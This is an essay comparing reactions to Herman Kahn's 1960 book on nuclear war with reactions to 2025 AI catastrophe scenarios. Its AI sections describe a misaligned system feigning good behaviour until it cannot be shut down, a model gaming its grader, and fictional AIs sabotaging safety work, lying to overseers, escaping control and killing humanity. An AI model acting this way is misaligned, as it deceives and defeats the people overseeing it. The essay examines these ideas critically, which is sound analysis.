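# The Backlash Against Detailed Accounts of Catastrophe, from Thermonuclear War to AI Doom

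## Kahn's book on nuclear war and the AI scenarios of 2025

A detailed catastrophe scenario is a step-by-step account of how a disaster could happen, with named actors, dates, mechanisms or death tolls. In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War*, which set out how a nuclear war might start, how the two sides might fight it and how a country might recover. Many readers thought nobody should have written such a book. Since 2025 people have had a similar argument about accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, above all the online scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In both cases, people disagree about whether describing a catastrophe in detail helps to avoid it.

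### Herman Kahn and the policy he wrote against

Kahn (1922–1983) trained as a physicist and left the California Institute of Technology without finishing his doctorate. In 1948 he joined RAND, a research organisation in California whose main client was the United States Air Force. Over the next eleven years he studied how weapons and strategy affect each other, and he advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal civil defence office and the Gaither Committee, which reported to President Eisenhower in 1957 on the country's defences against nuclear attack. In 1959 he gave twelve hours of lectures at Princeton University, which ghostwriters helped him turn into the book. He then left RAND and in 1961 co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank in New York State.

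American policy in the 1950s was called massive retaliation. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wanted to deter even fairly small-scale Soviet aggression by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable losses. Later writers often describe the policy as mutual assured destruction, a label that dates from the 1960s. The policy rested on a common picture of nuclear war in which each side would fire everything it had and both would perish. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, described this as the general belief of the time, along with the conclusion that nothing could be done to change the result.

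Anyone who held that belief had little reason to spend money on civil defence, meaning the shelters, evacuation plans and stockpiles that might reduce deaths in a war. Eisenhower opposed such programmes partly because he did not think a nuclear war was survivable and partly because of the cost, according to a *New Yorker* article by Louis Menand that Daily Kos excerpted. Menand added that RAND had its own reason to be unenthusiastic, since money spent on fallout shelters could have gone to the Air Force. Kahn's interest in shelters therefore put him at odds with the president and made him an awkward colleague at RAND.

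### What *On Thermonuclear War* contained

Kahn mainly argued that nuclear wars could differ greatly. The way a war began, the targets each side chose and the preparations each had made would decide whether a country lost two million people or a hundred million, and he thought a government had a duty to care about the difference. One table in the book matched numbers of dead to the years an economy would need to recover. In the 1959 paper he had already called thermonuclear war an unprecedented catastrophe in some ways but still "a limited catastrophe".

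Much of the book concerns how a war might start between leaders who were neither mad nor stupid. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of quotations compiled by a trustee of the Hudson Institute, reproduces the central passages. Suppose each side's bombers and missiles are vulnerable to surprise attack. Each government then knows that whoever strikes first gains a large advantage, and that the other knows it too. A minor crisis or an accident may persuade one of them that the other is about to fire, and firing first then appears safest. Kahn called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". His remedy was to protect the weapons, so that a government could safely wait and its opponent could see this. He also wanted both sides to accept higher costs and less effective forces to reduce the risk of accidental war.

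Kahn argued against relying on the threat of retaliation alone by asking what a president would do if the threat failed. Once the missiles had landed and his anger had cooled, the president would see that revenge could not undo the damage and might make matters worse. An enemy who could foresee this had reason to doubt the threat. Kahn therefore separated three tasks that massive retaliation had combined. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960), a RAND paper, also lists them: deterring a direct attack on the United States, deterring extreme provocations elsewhere by threatening a strategic strike, and deterring smaller provocations by limited responses that would make them unprofitable. A country with an unprotected population could hardly make the threat of a strategic strike over provocations elsewhere convincing, because carrying it out would be suicide.

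Kahn estimated that shelters could cut American deaths in a nuclear war from thirty million to ten million. He also argued that they would make war less likely, since Soviet planners would face an opponent that could survive one. To show that a country could recover from enormous losses, he pointed to the Soviet Union itself, which in the Second World War had lost a third of its wealth, along with control of territory holding 40 per cent of its people, and had rebuilt in six years. The precedent is weaker than he suggested. The Soviet losses were spread over four years, the unoccupied part of the country kept producing, allies sent supplies, and nobody had to farm land contaminated by fallout.

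The book's tone attracted as much notice as its argument. Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* (2005), a review of Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's study of Kahn, recalls that he mentioned casualties in the tens of millions "nonchalantly". He proposed that survivors sort food into five grades by radioactivity. Children and pregnant women would get the cleanest, and people over fifty would get the fourth grade, because he reasoned that most of them would die of something else before any cancer had time to develop. He hedged his figures with words such as "could" and "about", and put asides and jokes between them. A critic quoted in The American Conservative found the style "curiously chatty". The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005) reports that Ghamari-Tabrizi thought Kahn the only nuclear strategist who could have earned a living as a comedian. His lectures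 were full of the same humour, including a remark that parents might learn to love two-headed children twice as much.

Kahn's book on military strategy ran to more than 650 pages, yet it sold 14,000 copies in its first two months and about 30,000 in hardcover altogether. Kahn became a household name. People who had never heard of RAND could now read the kind of analysis that strategists had mostly kept among themselves, and some reviewers were furious.

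### The Doomsday Machine

The best-known idea in the book is a device that Kahn invented in order to reject it. He asked readers to suppose that ten billion dollars would buy a machine that could destroy all human life. Its owners bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If the computer registers, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it sets off the machine, and no one can intervene. In the text that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn concedes that, apart from the danger of coding errors, this looks like the ideal way to deter a direct attack. A Soviet leader who ordered one would kill himself and his whole population.

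He then made the idea more ridiculous by imagining that the United States published a criminal code for the Soviet Union and programmed the computer to blow up the world if the Soviets broke any part of it. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would presumably forbid the other side's machine.

Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accident and controllable. The Doomsday Machine makes an attack as unlikely as any device could, but it is not controllable. Planners must also consider that deterrence may fail, and the machine would then kill everyone, with no chance for anybody to reconsider. Kahn reported that nearly everyone he spoke to found the machine unacceptable. He had at first hesitated to discuss it because he feared that some colonel would issue a formal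 requirement for one.

Kahn's real target was what he called the Homicide Pact Machine, an arrangement in which any failure of deterrence leads automatically to the destruction of both countries. He thought it had many of the Doomsday Machine's faults in a milder form, and that it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. He implied that anyone who recoiled from the buried computer should also be uneasy about a national policy that worked in much the same way. Many people later remembered Kahn as an advocate of the Doomsday Machine. Ellsberg, also a former RAND analyst, recalled that Kahn was sure in 1961 that neither superpower had built such a system or ever would.

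### Why a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone

The argument behind the AI scenarios of 2025 does not depend on a particular date or company. It concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not want.

The argument begins with how companies train AI models. Engineers adjust the internal numbers of a very large neural network over many rounds of training until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Developers can write down the goals they want the system to have, but they cannot install those goals directly, and they cannot yet look inside to confirm that training produced them. Training also rewards what graders can check. If a grader cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, both earn the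 same reward, so a fall in detected lies may mean that the system has become more truthful or that it has become harder to catch.

So a very capable system may end up with aims that differ from the intended ones. The next step in the argument is that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, more influence and no risk of being switched off. A system intelligent enough to see this would also see that its makers would retrain it or shut it down if they discovered the mismatch, so it would have a reason to behave well until they no longer could. After that, people would be an obstacle, or would simply be taking up land and energy that the system could use for something else. The argument does not depend on the system hating people or being conscious. The web edition of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* compares its fictional AI's attitude towards people with most people's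 attitude towards insects.

An opponent can reject the conclusion by rejecting any one of these steps. Training might instil decent values well enough, progress might be slow enough for developers to find and correct each failure, or superior intelligence might not translate quickly into physical power. The experiments that the scenario's writers cite bear mainly on the early steps. For example, OpenAI researchers found a model cheating its grading system during training after writing "let's hack" in its reasoning notes. This is good evidence that training can produce unintended behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a later system would form lasting plans against its makers. The writers acknowledge that researchers do not agree on what goals advanced systems would have.

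### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented the argument as a chronicle. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean came from AI policy and safety work. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a story, which they published on 3 April 2025. They started from the present, wrote what they thought would happen next, and continued period by period until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than a hundred people.

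The story runs in short dated chapters, beginning in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants. It mainly follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands for whichever firm is in the lead. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its latest model. In March a successor can write code better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which make its algorithmic progress four times as fast. By September a system called Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 cares about succeeding at research tasks and treats the company's rules as an annoyance, much as an ambitious chief executive treats regulations. Its monitors find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, and somebody leaks the internal memo on these findings to the *New York Times*. In October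 a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with suggestive but inconclusive evidence against it and China two months behind.

From this point the scenario has two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the successor makes itself indispensable to officials, generals and the public. The American and Chinese systems drive an arms race, then offer to end it in 2029 through a treaty that replaces both with a single jointly designed AI. The new AI in fact serves the two old systems. By 2030 its factories have run out of room. In the middle of that year it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the few survivors.

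In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes six to four the other way. Engineers cut the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their memories, question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They shut the system down and build a less capable one that has to reason in plain English that people can read. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, treated this requirement as the decisive difference between the branches and hoped that real researchers would remember the story when they faced the same choice. The United States then merges its leading AI projects, and a superintelligence that seems trustworthy arrives in April 2028. Even in this ending, according to Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, superintelligent systems negotiate the new world order on their countries' behalf, power concentrates among those who own or control the AI, and most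 people live on a basic income.

The writers said that they aimed at predictive accuracy, that neither ending was a recommendation, and that they were describing one of many possible futures. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he thought it valuable to work through a specific hypothesis even if it was unlikely. A note that the team added to the website in November 2025 explains that the year in the title was their single most likely year for human-level AI at the time of publication, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the team's next scenario, wrote that millions of people had read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance, but gave no source for the count. The next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the team would like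 to happen: a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Some people who worry about AI thought *AI 2027* too hopeful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on its website, praised the scenario but called the race ending the only realistic path in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like the present ones, everyone will die. They say governments should therefore agree to halt the work worldwide and enforce the halt.

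The first part of the book sets out the general argument, the middle part tells a story, and the last part proposes a remedy. In the story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI, Sable, which does much of its reasoning in a form its makers cannot read. Sable conceals its intentions, gets copies of itself out of the company's control, and gathers money and human helpers. It later spreads an engineered virus that causes cancer, and the sick and shrinking population comes to depend on AI for treatment and labour. People help build the machines that replace them, and in the end the planet is transformed and everyone on it dies.

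Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome but do not claim to predict the route. They compare the situation to a chess game against a far stronger program, where a spectator can be confident who will win without being able to predict a single move. They tell the story of Sable to make one possible route imaginable. Kokotajlo's team instead extrapolated forward from trends, month by month, and claimed much less certainty about how things would end.

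### Survivable and likely

Kahn's readers already believed that a nuclear war would end everything, and many were disturbed by his long, good-humoured argument that it might not. The AI writers describe an outcome that nobody could call survivable, and their critics mostly object that the scenarios present it as probable, or even as scheduled.

The contrast is imperfect, because Kahn also had views on likelihood, fearing a cataclysm by 2000 and perhaps as early as 1965, and because one branch of *AI 2027* leaves humanity alive. But the two kinds of work put most of their detail in different places. Kahn's most notorious pages describe life after the war, with its contaminated food and slow recovery, and a critic has to show that they offer false comfort. The detail in *AI 2027* is mostly about the period before the disaster, including the dates, committee votes and research speeds, and a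 critic has to show that this chain of events is much less probable than it feels to someone who has just read it.

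## The charge that planning for nuclear war in detail was callous

James R. Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, reviewed *On Thermonuclear War* there in March 1961. He asked whether Herman Kahn existed, because he found it hard to believe that anyone could think or write that way. He accused Kahn of "bloodthirsty irrationality" and called the book "a moral tract on mass murder", complaining that it taught readers how to plan, carry out and justify the killing. *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, later quoted both phrases to show how fiercely people disagreed about Kahn.

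The word "murder" fits some of Kahn's proposals better than others. Shelters themselves kill nobody, but Kahn wanted them partly to back up the threat of a first strike. Even a strike limited to missile bases would have killed a great many Soviet civilians.

Other readers objected mainly to Kahn's manner. He wanted survivors to carry radiation meters because he expected that "if one man vomits, everybody vomits" and that healthy people would then believe they were ill, according to Books & Culture's *How to Think the Unthinkable* (2005). A critic who reviewed one of his later books in The New York Review of Books in 1965 remembered a scene in which one survivor tells another to pull himself together and get back to work, since he has received only ten roentgens. Kahn was roughly right about the medicine, because a dose that small does not make people sick. Readers who hated the passage disliked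 its treatment of the aftermath of a nuclear attack as a problem of staff morale.

People had made the same complaint before Kahn's book came out, and the book gave them a single author to be angry with. *Human Survival*, a magazine piece from March 1960, protested that men in high places in Washington talked "in technical terms" of sacrificing 50 to 150 million Americans while expecting to kill even more Russians.

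### A divided reception

The reviewer for The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, predicted in February 1961 that anyone who finished the book would be angry, and that their earlier opinions would determine where they directed the anger. The reviewer admired Kahn's precision. Other writers only called for the country to "alert our strategic forces," while Kahn described what that might involve, such as putting more aircraft on alert, beginning missile countdowns and sending decision-makers to protected posts. The reviewer also thought Kahn's arms control proposals, at least fifteen in all, were extremely intelligent.

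*And Where Will I Get A Malted?*, a notice of Kahn's book in the left-wing quarterly Dissent, begins with a comic tale about a man who sleeps at concerts, at mass meetings and at his own wedding, and who has already slept through seven big fires. The magazine lists the piece under Moishe Nadir, a Yiddish humorist who died in 1943 and so cannot have had Kahn in mind. The joke seems to be that anybody who could read Kahn calmly was asleep in the same way. Another contributor warned in Dissent's *A Tract For Our Times* that the arms race was approaching a point where "not even Herman Kahn can find statistical consolation".

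The prediction in the Crimson does not explain Kahn's admirers well, because several of them wanted disarmament. Hubert Humphrey, a liberal senator, praised the book's intellectual honesty and put an abridged version into the Congressional Record, according to The American Conservative. Norman Thomas, the veteran socialist, hoped to reduce all armies to police forces, and he told people who shared that hope that Kahn deserved their attention. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, respected Kahn for asking what survivors' lives would be like. Ralph Lapp, a physicist who wrote about the dangers of fallout, classed him as a disarmer. Kirkus Reviews suggested that Kahn's second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), might change honest minds on the edges of the anti-nuclear movement.

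A reader who wanted fewer weapons could find plenty of support in Kahn's account of accidents, vulnerable bombers and governments frightened into firing first. People who feared nuclear war therefore did not have to react to it as Newman did.

### Objections to the assumptions

Some hostile reviewers did not object to counting the dead but thought that Kahn had done it badly. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations in 1940 had helped to show that an atomic bomb was possible, reviewed the book for the *Spectator*. In *Agonising Misappraisal*, Peierls (1961) agreed that people refuse to think about unpleasant facts, and he praised Kahn's warning against sloppy predictions. Experts had expected air raids of a certain weight to make cities uninhabitable, but English and German cities later lived through raids that heavy.

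Peierls objected to the assumptions behind Kahn's tables. Kahn supposed that an attacker would aim at missile and bomber bases rather than waste weapons on cities, that production after the war would fall only in proportion to the resources destroyed, and that a government would survive to ration food and petrol. Peierls was staggered by Kahn's admission, on page 92, that he had studied blast, radioactivity and casualties as if each occurred by itself, and that one could not help having doubts about what would follow if they all came together. He was quite unconvinced by Kahn's conclusion that a country might, in some circumstances and with enough preparation, tolerate the loss of its major cities and perhaps twenty million people.

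Alan Shuttleworth gave a ruder version in *Thinking the Unthinkable*, his discussion of Kahn's second book in New Left Review. He agreed that civil defence could in principle make a nuclear war survivable, and pointed out that the casualty rate would also be very low if everyone moved to the moon. He thought Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions, and he blamed the method. Kahn had compared his scenarios with the simplified models of physicists, who calculate from only the features of a situation that interest them.

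A better study could in principle answer objections of this kind. But Peierls also wrote that a layman would try to picture all the terrible things happening at once, while the experts looked at them one at a time because their interplay was harder to express in numbers. Much of the suffering would come from this interplay, for instance when a burned person cannot reach a hospital that has lost its staff and water. This bears on the moral charge, because Kahn's tables left that suffering out even though he had no wish to conceal it.

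### Whether the work hardens the people who do it

William Lee Miller, a scholar of ethics and politics, wrote the most measured of the moral criticisms. His review, *Which Unthinkable Thoughts Do We Think?* (1961), appeared in April in Worldview, a magazine on ethics and foreign affairs. Kahn's letter in reply, headed *On Thermonuclear War* (1961) and printed there in October, quotes the review at length. According to the letter, Miller defended Kahn against the "naive" habit of blaming writers for the world they describe. But he charged Kahn with amorality, meaning that Kahn had left out moral judgement. Miller thought technical and mathematical methods could yield important knowledge about social problems but were "fatally defective" at the highest moral level.

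Miller believed that people should contemplate modern war with "a certain awe" and should not overcome their revulsion at weapons of mass destruction. He compared strategists to clergy, who handle holy things every day and grow insensitive to holiness. Kahn answered that awe was the worst frame of mind for research, and that readers with strong moral feelings were unlikely to lose them by reading a technical book. The two men disagreed partly about a fact, whether familiarity weakens moral feeling, and neither offered much evidence.

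In 1984 Carol Cohn, an American feminist scholar, attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy with 47 other college teachers, which she described in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987). The lecturers were civilians who moved between government posts, universities and think tanks. After two weeks of their calm talk about nuclear war, she wanted to know how anyone could think like this, and she stayed for a year at the host university's centre on defence technology and arms control. She joined in the life of the group as a participant observer, attending lectures, talking with analysts, and interviewing graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

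Cohn thought the analysts unusually charming, intelligent and decent, and she liked many of them. In a shorter version of the article, she rejected insanity and evil as explanations and asked how sane men of goodwill could reach results that seemed to her irrational and immoral. Newman had written as if the trouble lay in Kahn's character, but Cohn attributed it to training, which could affect anybody and, she reported, had affected her. The more conversations she joined, the less frightened of nuclear war she became.

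Cohn's account is first-hand, and she was candid about a change that did not flatter her. But she was one observer at one centre, with nobody to compare herself with. People become less afraid of many things as they learn about them, whatever vocabulary they use, and a good deal of her fear could have faded over a year anyway.

Colleen Larkin, a political scientist who works on nuclear strategy, described much the same change in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025). She recalled reading Cohn as a student in 2016, feeling somewhat repulsed by the strategists, and deciding to master their language as a kind of dare. Years later she noticed that she was growing impatient with newcomers who recoiled from the jargon and fell silent, and she attributed her disdain to indoctrination. Her account supports Cohn's but is not independent of it, because she had learned from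 Cohn's article what to look for.

There is some evidence that working on nuclear war did not make everyone callous. Larkin also described how a discussion of civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear war nearly led to a fistfight among nuclear professionals. Daniel Ellsberg spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons after working on war plans at RAND.

Researchers could test the claim properly by following trainee strategists and similar students of another subject for several years, measuring how much each group feared nuclear war and how many deaths its members would accept. Even if the strategists turned out to feel less, their judgment might not be worse. Someone who felt less horror than Miller thought proper might still work harder than he did to prevent a war.

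### Words that leave out the victims

Cohn thought that the language itself did much to harden analysts. She called it "technostrategic" and gave dozens of examples. Analysts said "countervalue attacks" when they meant burning cities, and "collateral damage" when they meant dead people. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation, and the term implied that radiation was the only dirty part of killing. Analysts described attacks on missiles and command posts as "surgically clean", although official estimates of the deaths from such an attack ranged from two million to fifty million. Warheads landed in a "footprint", and when one warhead destroyed another from the same side, it was called "fratricide". Analysts used words like "kill" and "survivability" mainly about weapons.

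Cohn quoted many sexual phrases, but she warned against inferring the speakers' motives from their metaphors. She asked instead how the words helped people do their work. When an officer on a nuclear submarine invited her group to reach through a hole and pat a missile, she noticed that people pat babies and pets, so the gesture made the weapon seem small and harmless.

She also found the language fun, as did nearly everyone she observed, hawks and doves alike. The president was supposed to direct a nuclear war from an airborne command post, whose initials analysts pronounced "kneecap". Few of them believed he would have time to reach the plane. Cohn suspected that people could discuss the idea seriously only because they could also mock it. The jokes in Kahn's lectures may similarly have kept audiences listening to material they might otherwise have refused to hear.

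To show what the vocabulary left out, Cohn set a passage based on survivors' memories of the atomic bombing, with burned and faceless figures screaming in the dust, beside a general's remarks about maintaining communications in a "nuclear environment". She argued that the general's terms could not describe the first scene because they were the terms of people who use the weapons. Someone who learned the language began to speak as a planner instead of a possible victim.

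As an experiment, she asked the analysts well-informed questions in ordinary English. They treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she adopted their jargon, and they then had long, instructive conversations with her. But the more fluent she became, the harder she found it to express her own concerns. The word "peace", for example, had no place in the discussion.

Parts of this claim can be tested. Researchers could describe the same strike to one group as collateral damage from a counterforce attack, and to another with the burns and the number of dead children, then ask whether each group would approve. They could also check whether analysts who use the technical terms estimate deaths less accurately. Cohn's experiment in plain English shows that people needed the jargon to be included in the conversation, at least at that centre, but it cannot show that the jargon changed anyone's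 advice. Larkin left open whether sanitised language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

This criticism does not fit Kahn well, because he wrote openly about the dead, the vomiting and the contaminated food. Newman and others objected that he was far too explicit, while Cohn objected that the analysts she described were too vague. The two complaints are compatible if it matters whose experience the detail describes. Kahn's detail is mostly the kind a manager would need, and the vomiting man appears chiefly as a threat to other people's morale.

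### War as one option among several

Even a strategist who kept all his feelings and spoke plainly could persuade readers that nuclear war was a reasonable choice. Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) sharpened this worry by arranging conflict on a ladder of forty-four rungs, from ordinary Cold War quarrels through many kinds of limited nuclear attack to a war in which both sides fire everything. The critic in The New York Review of Books wrote that most people did not want nuclear war explained this way because they saw its unthinkability as the only guarantee against it, and that Kahn had made it banal by showing how nations might fight one by degrees.

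The same critic did not think Kahn was a monster. The review suggested that he was probably only trying to be unemotional, and that his loose vocabulary had made him seem callous. The objection was to the book's effect on readers, whatever Kahn felt. Such books could have that effect without making war more likely, since people may come to accept an idea that their governments never act on.

Shuttleworth offered a little evidence that opinion had moved, reporting that Kahn's case for controlled nuclear wars had already become orthodoxy among western strategists. That shows what specialists believed, but not that Kahn's detail had persuaded them, and it is weak evidence of what the public thought. A contributor to Partisan Review (1962), a New York literary and political quarterly, blamed the public. This writer had opposed the mass bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World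 War, and thought Americans had learned total war from the Nazis and then surpassed them at it. The writer believed that frustration and a lack of compassion had made millions willing to consider nuclear war. If so, the strategists were working for a country that had accepted the killing of civilians some fifteen years before Kahn's book.

The political theorist Philip Green developed the argument in *Deadly Logic* (1966), where he held that deterrence theorists claimed the authority of science for political and moral choices. Before an analyst can calculate whether shelters or missiles give better value, he has to decide what counts as a tolerable loss, what the enemy wants and which alternatives to compare. Green thought the analysts had made most of the important decisions at this stage, where readers impressed by the tables would not look for them. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*,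 a 1964 essay in Dissent, makes the related complaint that Kahn showed almost anything could happen in a war, then called for enormous spending without giving any reason to think his scenarios likely.

Green's criticism can be partly tested. Anyone can list a strategic study's assumptions, vary them within reasonable limits and see whether its recommendation changes. If it does, the recommendation depended on the analyst's choice of assumptions. To test the effect on readers, researchers could give one group an account of national recovery after a nuclear war, give a second group nothing of the kind, and compare how acceptable each group finds such a war. Neither test could establish how many deaths a country ought to accept to defend its allies.

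### Whether some things should be calculated at all

Very few of the critics opposed all study of nuclear war. Peierls wanted more realistic assumptions, and Miller accepted that technical work produced knowledge. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1963) was as impatient with people who refused to think as with people who thought a nuclear war could be won. The reviewer also considered surrender, which the strategists seldom discussed, and suggested that everyone still alive after a nuclear exchange would wish they had surrendered, if that could have prevented it. The reviewer concluded that nothing was worth a nuclear war, because "nothing we value will survive it".

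The reviewer's conclusion rests on a prediction, although it sounds like a purely moral principle. Kahn's central argument was that this prediction would be false for many nuclear wars. If he was right about even some of them, the reviewer would need another reason for refusing to fight those wars.

Anatol Rapoport made a version of this charge in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He was a mathematician at the University of Michigan who had done important work on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, so strategists could hardly accuse him of misunderstanding their tools. Part of his argument was technical. To choose rationally between risky policies, a planner needs a probability for each outcome and a number for how good or bad it would be. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from past fires, but there is no such record for thermonuclear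 war. Rapoport thought that a planner who supplied a figure anyway was presenting an attitude as a measurement.

The rest of Rapoport's argument would hold even if the probabilities were perfectly accurate. A strategist asks how to gain an advantage over an opponent. Rapoport argued that a person guided by conscience must also ask what sort of person he will become by gaining it, and cannot simply weigh the answer against the benefits. No experiment could show whether Rapoport was right.

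Road engineers and hospital managers work out how many deaths a policy will cause or prevent, and most of us would think them irresponsible if they did not, so a critic of Herman Kahn has to explain what makes nuclear planning different. One possible answer is that the engineer counts deaths he is trying to reduce, while the strategist also counts deaths he proposes to threaten and, if the threat fails, to inflict. On that view, Kahn's estimate that shelters could save twenty million Americans was ordinary public planning, but his calculations of what American missiles would do to the Soviet Union needed a moral defence.

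## The defence that refusing to look at details makes disaster more likely

After James Newman asked in *Scientific American* whether Herman Kahn existed, Kahn joked that he had responded by gaining another ten pounds, according to the Washington Examiner. Kahn also offered the magazine an article in reply. In the usual telling, the editor, Dennis Flanagan, declined it because he saw little point in thinking about the unthinkable and preferred to think about ways to prevent a nuclear war.

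Flanagan was entitled to choose what his magazine printed, but his distinction is hard to maintain. Kahn's advice to protect bombers, so that a frightened government could safely wait, was meant to prevent war, and he had reached it by working out in detail how a war might start.

Kahn (1962) made his case at length in *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. In its opening chapter, "In Defense of Thinking", he complained that many critics ignored whether his views were correct and asked only whether anyone should have written about the subject. Some thought nobody should study nuclear war in detail, while others would have left the work to the government or kept the results from the public.

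### What silence costs

Kahn began with Victorian England, where, he wrote, thousands of girls a year were forced or tricked into brothels. He thought the trade lasted longer there than on the Continent partly because respectable people could not discuss it, so nobody could rouse the public against it and girls grew up unaware of the danger. He saw the same pattern in illness. People could by then talk about cancer and tuberculosis, but thousands still went untreated because they were ashamed, did not know the symptoms or could not bear to think about the disease.

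The Victorian history gives him mixed support. People had argued publicly about prostitution since the 1860s, when Josephine Butler campaigned against laws that let the police force suspected prostitutes to have medical inspections. In 1885 the journalist W. T. Stead published a lurid series on child prostitution. Its explicit detail moved Parliament, which had been stalling for years, to raise the age of consent from thirteen to sixteen within weeks. But Stead had arranged the purchase of a girl to prove his point, and went to prison for it, and historians think campaigners greatly exaggerated the scale of the trade. The hurried Act that raised the age of consent also contained the clause under which a court later imprisoned Oscar Wilde.

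Kahn accepted that people may do better to ignore an evil if thinking about it cannot reduce it. Everyone will die, he wrote, and it is a good thing that few of us dwell on it. He objected to silence only where it increased the danger. His defence therefore depends on the factual claim that studying nuclear war in detail makes it less likely or less deadly. The analogy with disease cannot establish this, because a patient who learns about a tumour can go to a doctor, while most readers who learned about fallout could do very little.

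He also compared his critics to ancient kings who punished messengers for bringing bad news, which delayed the news but did not change it. The comparison fits the existence of the weapons, which was a fact whether or not anyone wanted to hear it. It fits Kahn's account of the war less well, because a messenger reports something that has happened and Kahn was describing something that had not. His critics could fairly ask how he knew what such a war would be like.

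Kahn thought people could either overestimate or underestimate the danger of war. Those who assumed the worst was inevitable would make no preparations, and might favour surrender or a preventive war. To show how easily people underestimate the danger, he recalled that Lloyd's of London had offered odds of 32 to 1 in December 1938 against a war in 1939, as Wohlstetter notes. Ten of twelve European reporters polled on 7 August 1939 also expected no war, less than a month before Germany invaded Poland. Kahn chose a case in which war came, but his own fear of a cataclysm by 2000 would be an example of overestimating the danger.

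### The surgeon and his patient

Critics suspected that anyone who could study nuclear war calmly must be callous, or must like war. Kahn answered that people also suspect surgeons of being repressed sadists, and that a sadist who had channelled his urges into surgery could still be useful. He added that nobody shows a surgeon photographs of the patient's children during an operation, or expects a textbook to caption a picture "A particularly deplorable tumor". Kahn wrote that the ideal analyst would have "disciplined empathy", but that the mind recoils from thinking hard about such a war while staying constantly aware of the human tragedy.

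This is a good reply to critics who judge the work by the character of the person doing it, but a weaker one to critics who ask what the work is for. A surgeon operates on somebody who has agreed to it and stands to benefit. Kahn wrote that striking first would bring an advantage in most circumstances short of automatic mutual annihilation, and he wanted the United States to have a "not incredible first-strike capability". According to Commentary's *Know-It-All*, an admiring review of a Kahn biography by one of his friends, he expected this capability to deter provocations and make the country harder to blackmail.

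Kahn could say that such a force was defensive, but Soviet planners would have to guess its purpose, and he had himself warned that an enemy who thinks you are about to shoot may shoot first. Unlike a tumour studied by a surgeon, they could also read his work and change their plans in response. The Rising Powers Initiative's *Kahn, Herman* reports that towards the end of his life he supported a policy of no first use, which he said he had advocated for more than twenty years. That policy is hard to reconcile with the first-strike capability, and a Soviet reader of the 1960 book would have had good reason to concentrate on the capability.

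Medical research on dangerous germs is a closer comparison, since the same knowledge can help somebody make a vaccine or a weapon. Few people think nobody should study germs, although many want limits on what scientists make and publish. Kahn's work on accidents and protected missiles is easy to defend by that standard. He wanted the Soviet Union to understand it too, because each side is safer if the other does not feel rushed to launch. His work on striking first needed a separate justification.

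### The cathedral

Kahn thought that analysis and criticism needed a factual, sometimes colourful manner, and that awe was for worship. "One does not do research in a cathedral," he wrote. He saw the jarring effect of everyday language as a reason to use it, because a realistic discussion of nuclear war ought to be disturbing. Elsewhere in the book, he defended his jokes by arguing that horrified people analyse and listen poorly.

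Both horrified and offended people may well listen badly. The critic in The New York Review of Books thought the loose vocabulary of Kahn's first book had made his sharp analysis easy for opponents to dismiss. Kahn had needed to learn that there was "a delicate line" between shaking people out of apathy and shocking them. The critic believed Kahn had applied this lesson in his second book and overdone it in his third.

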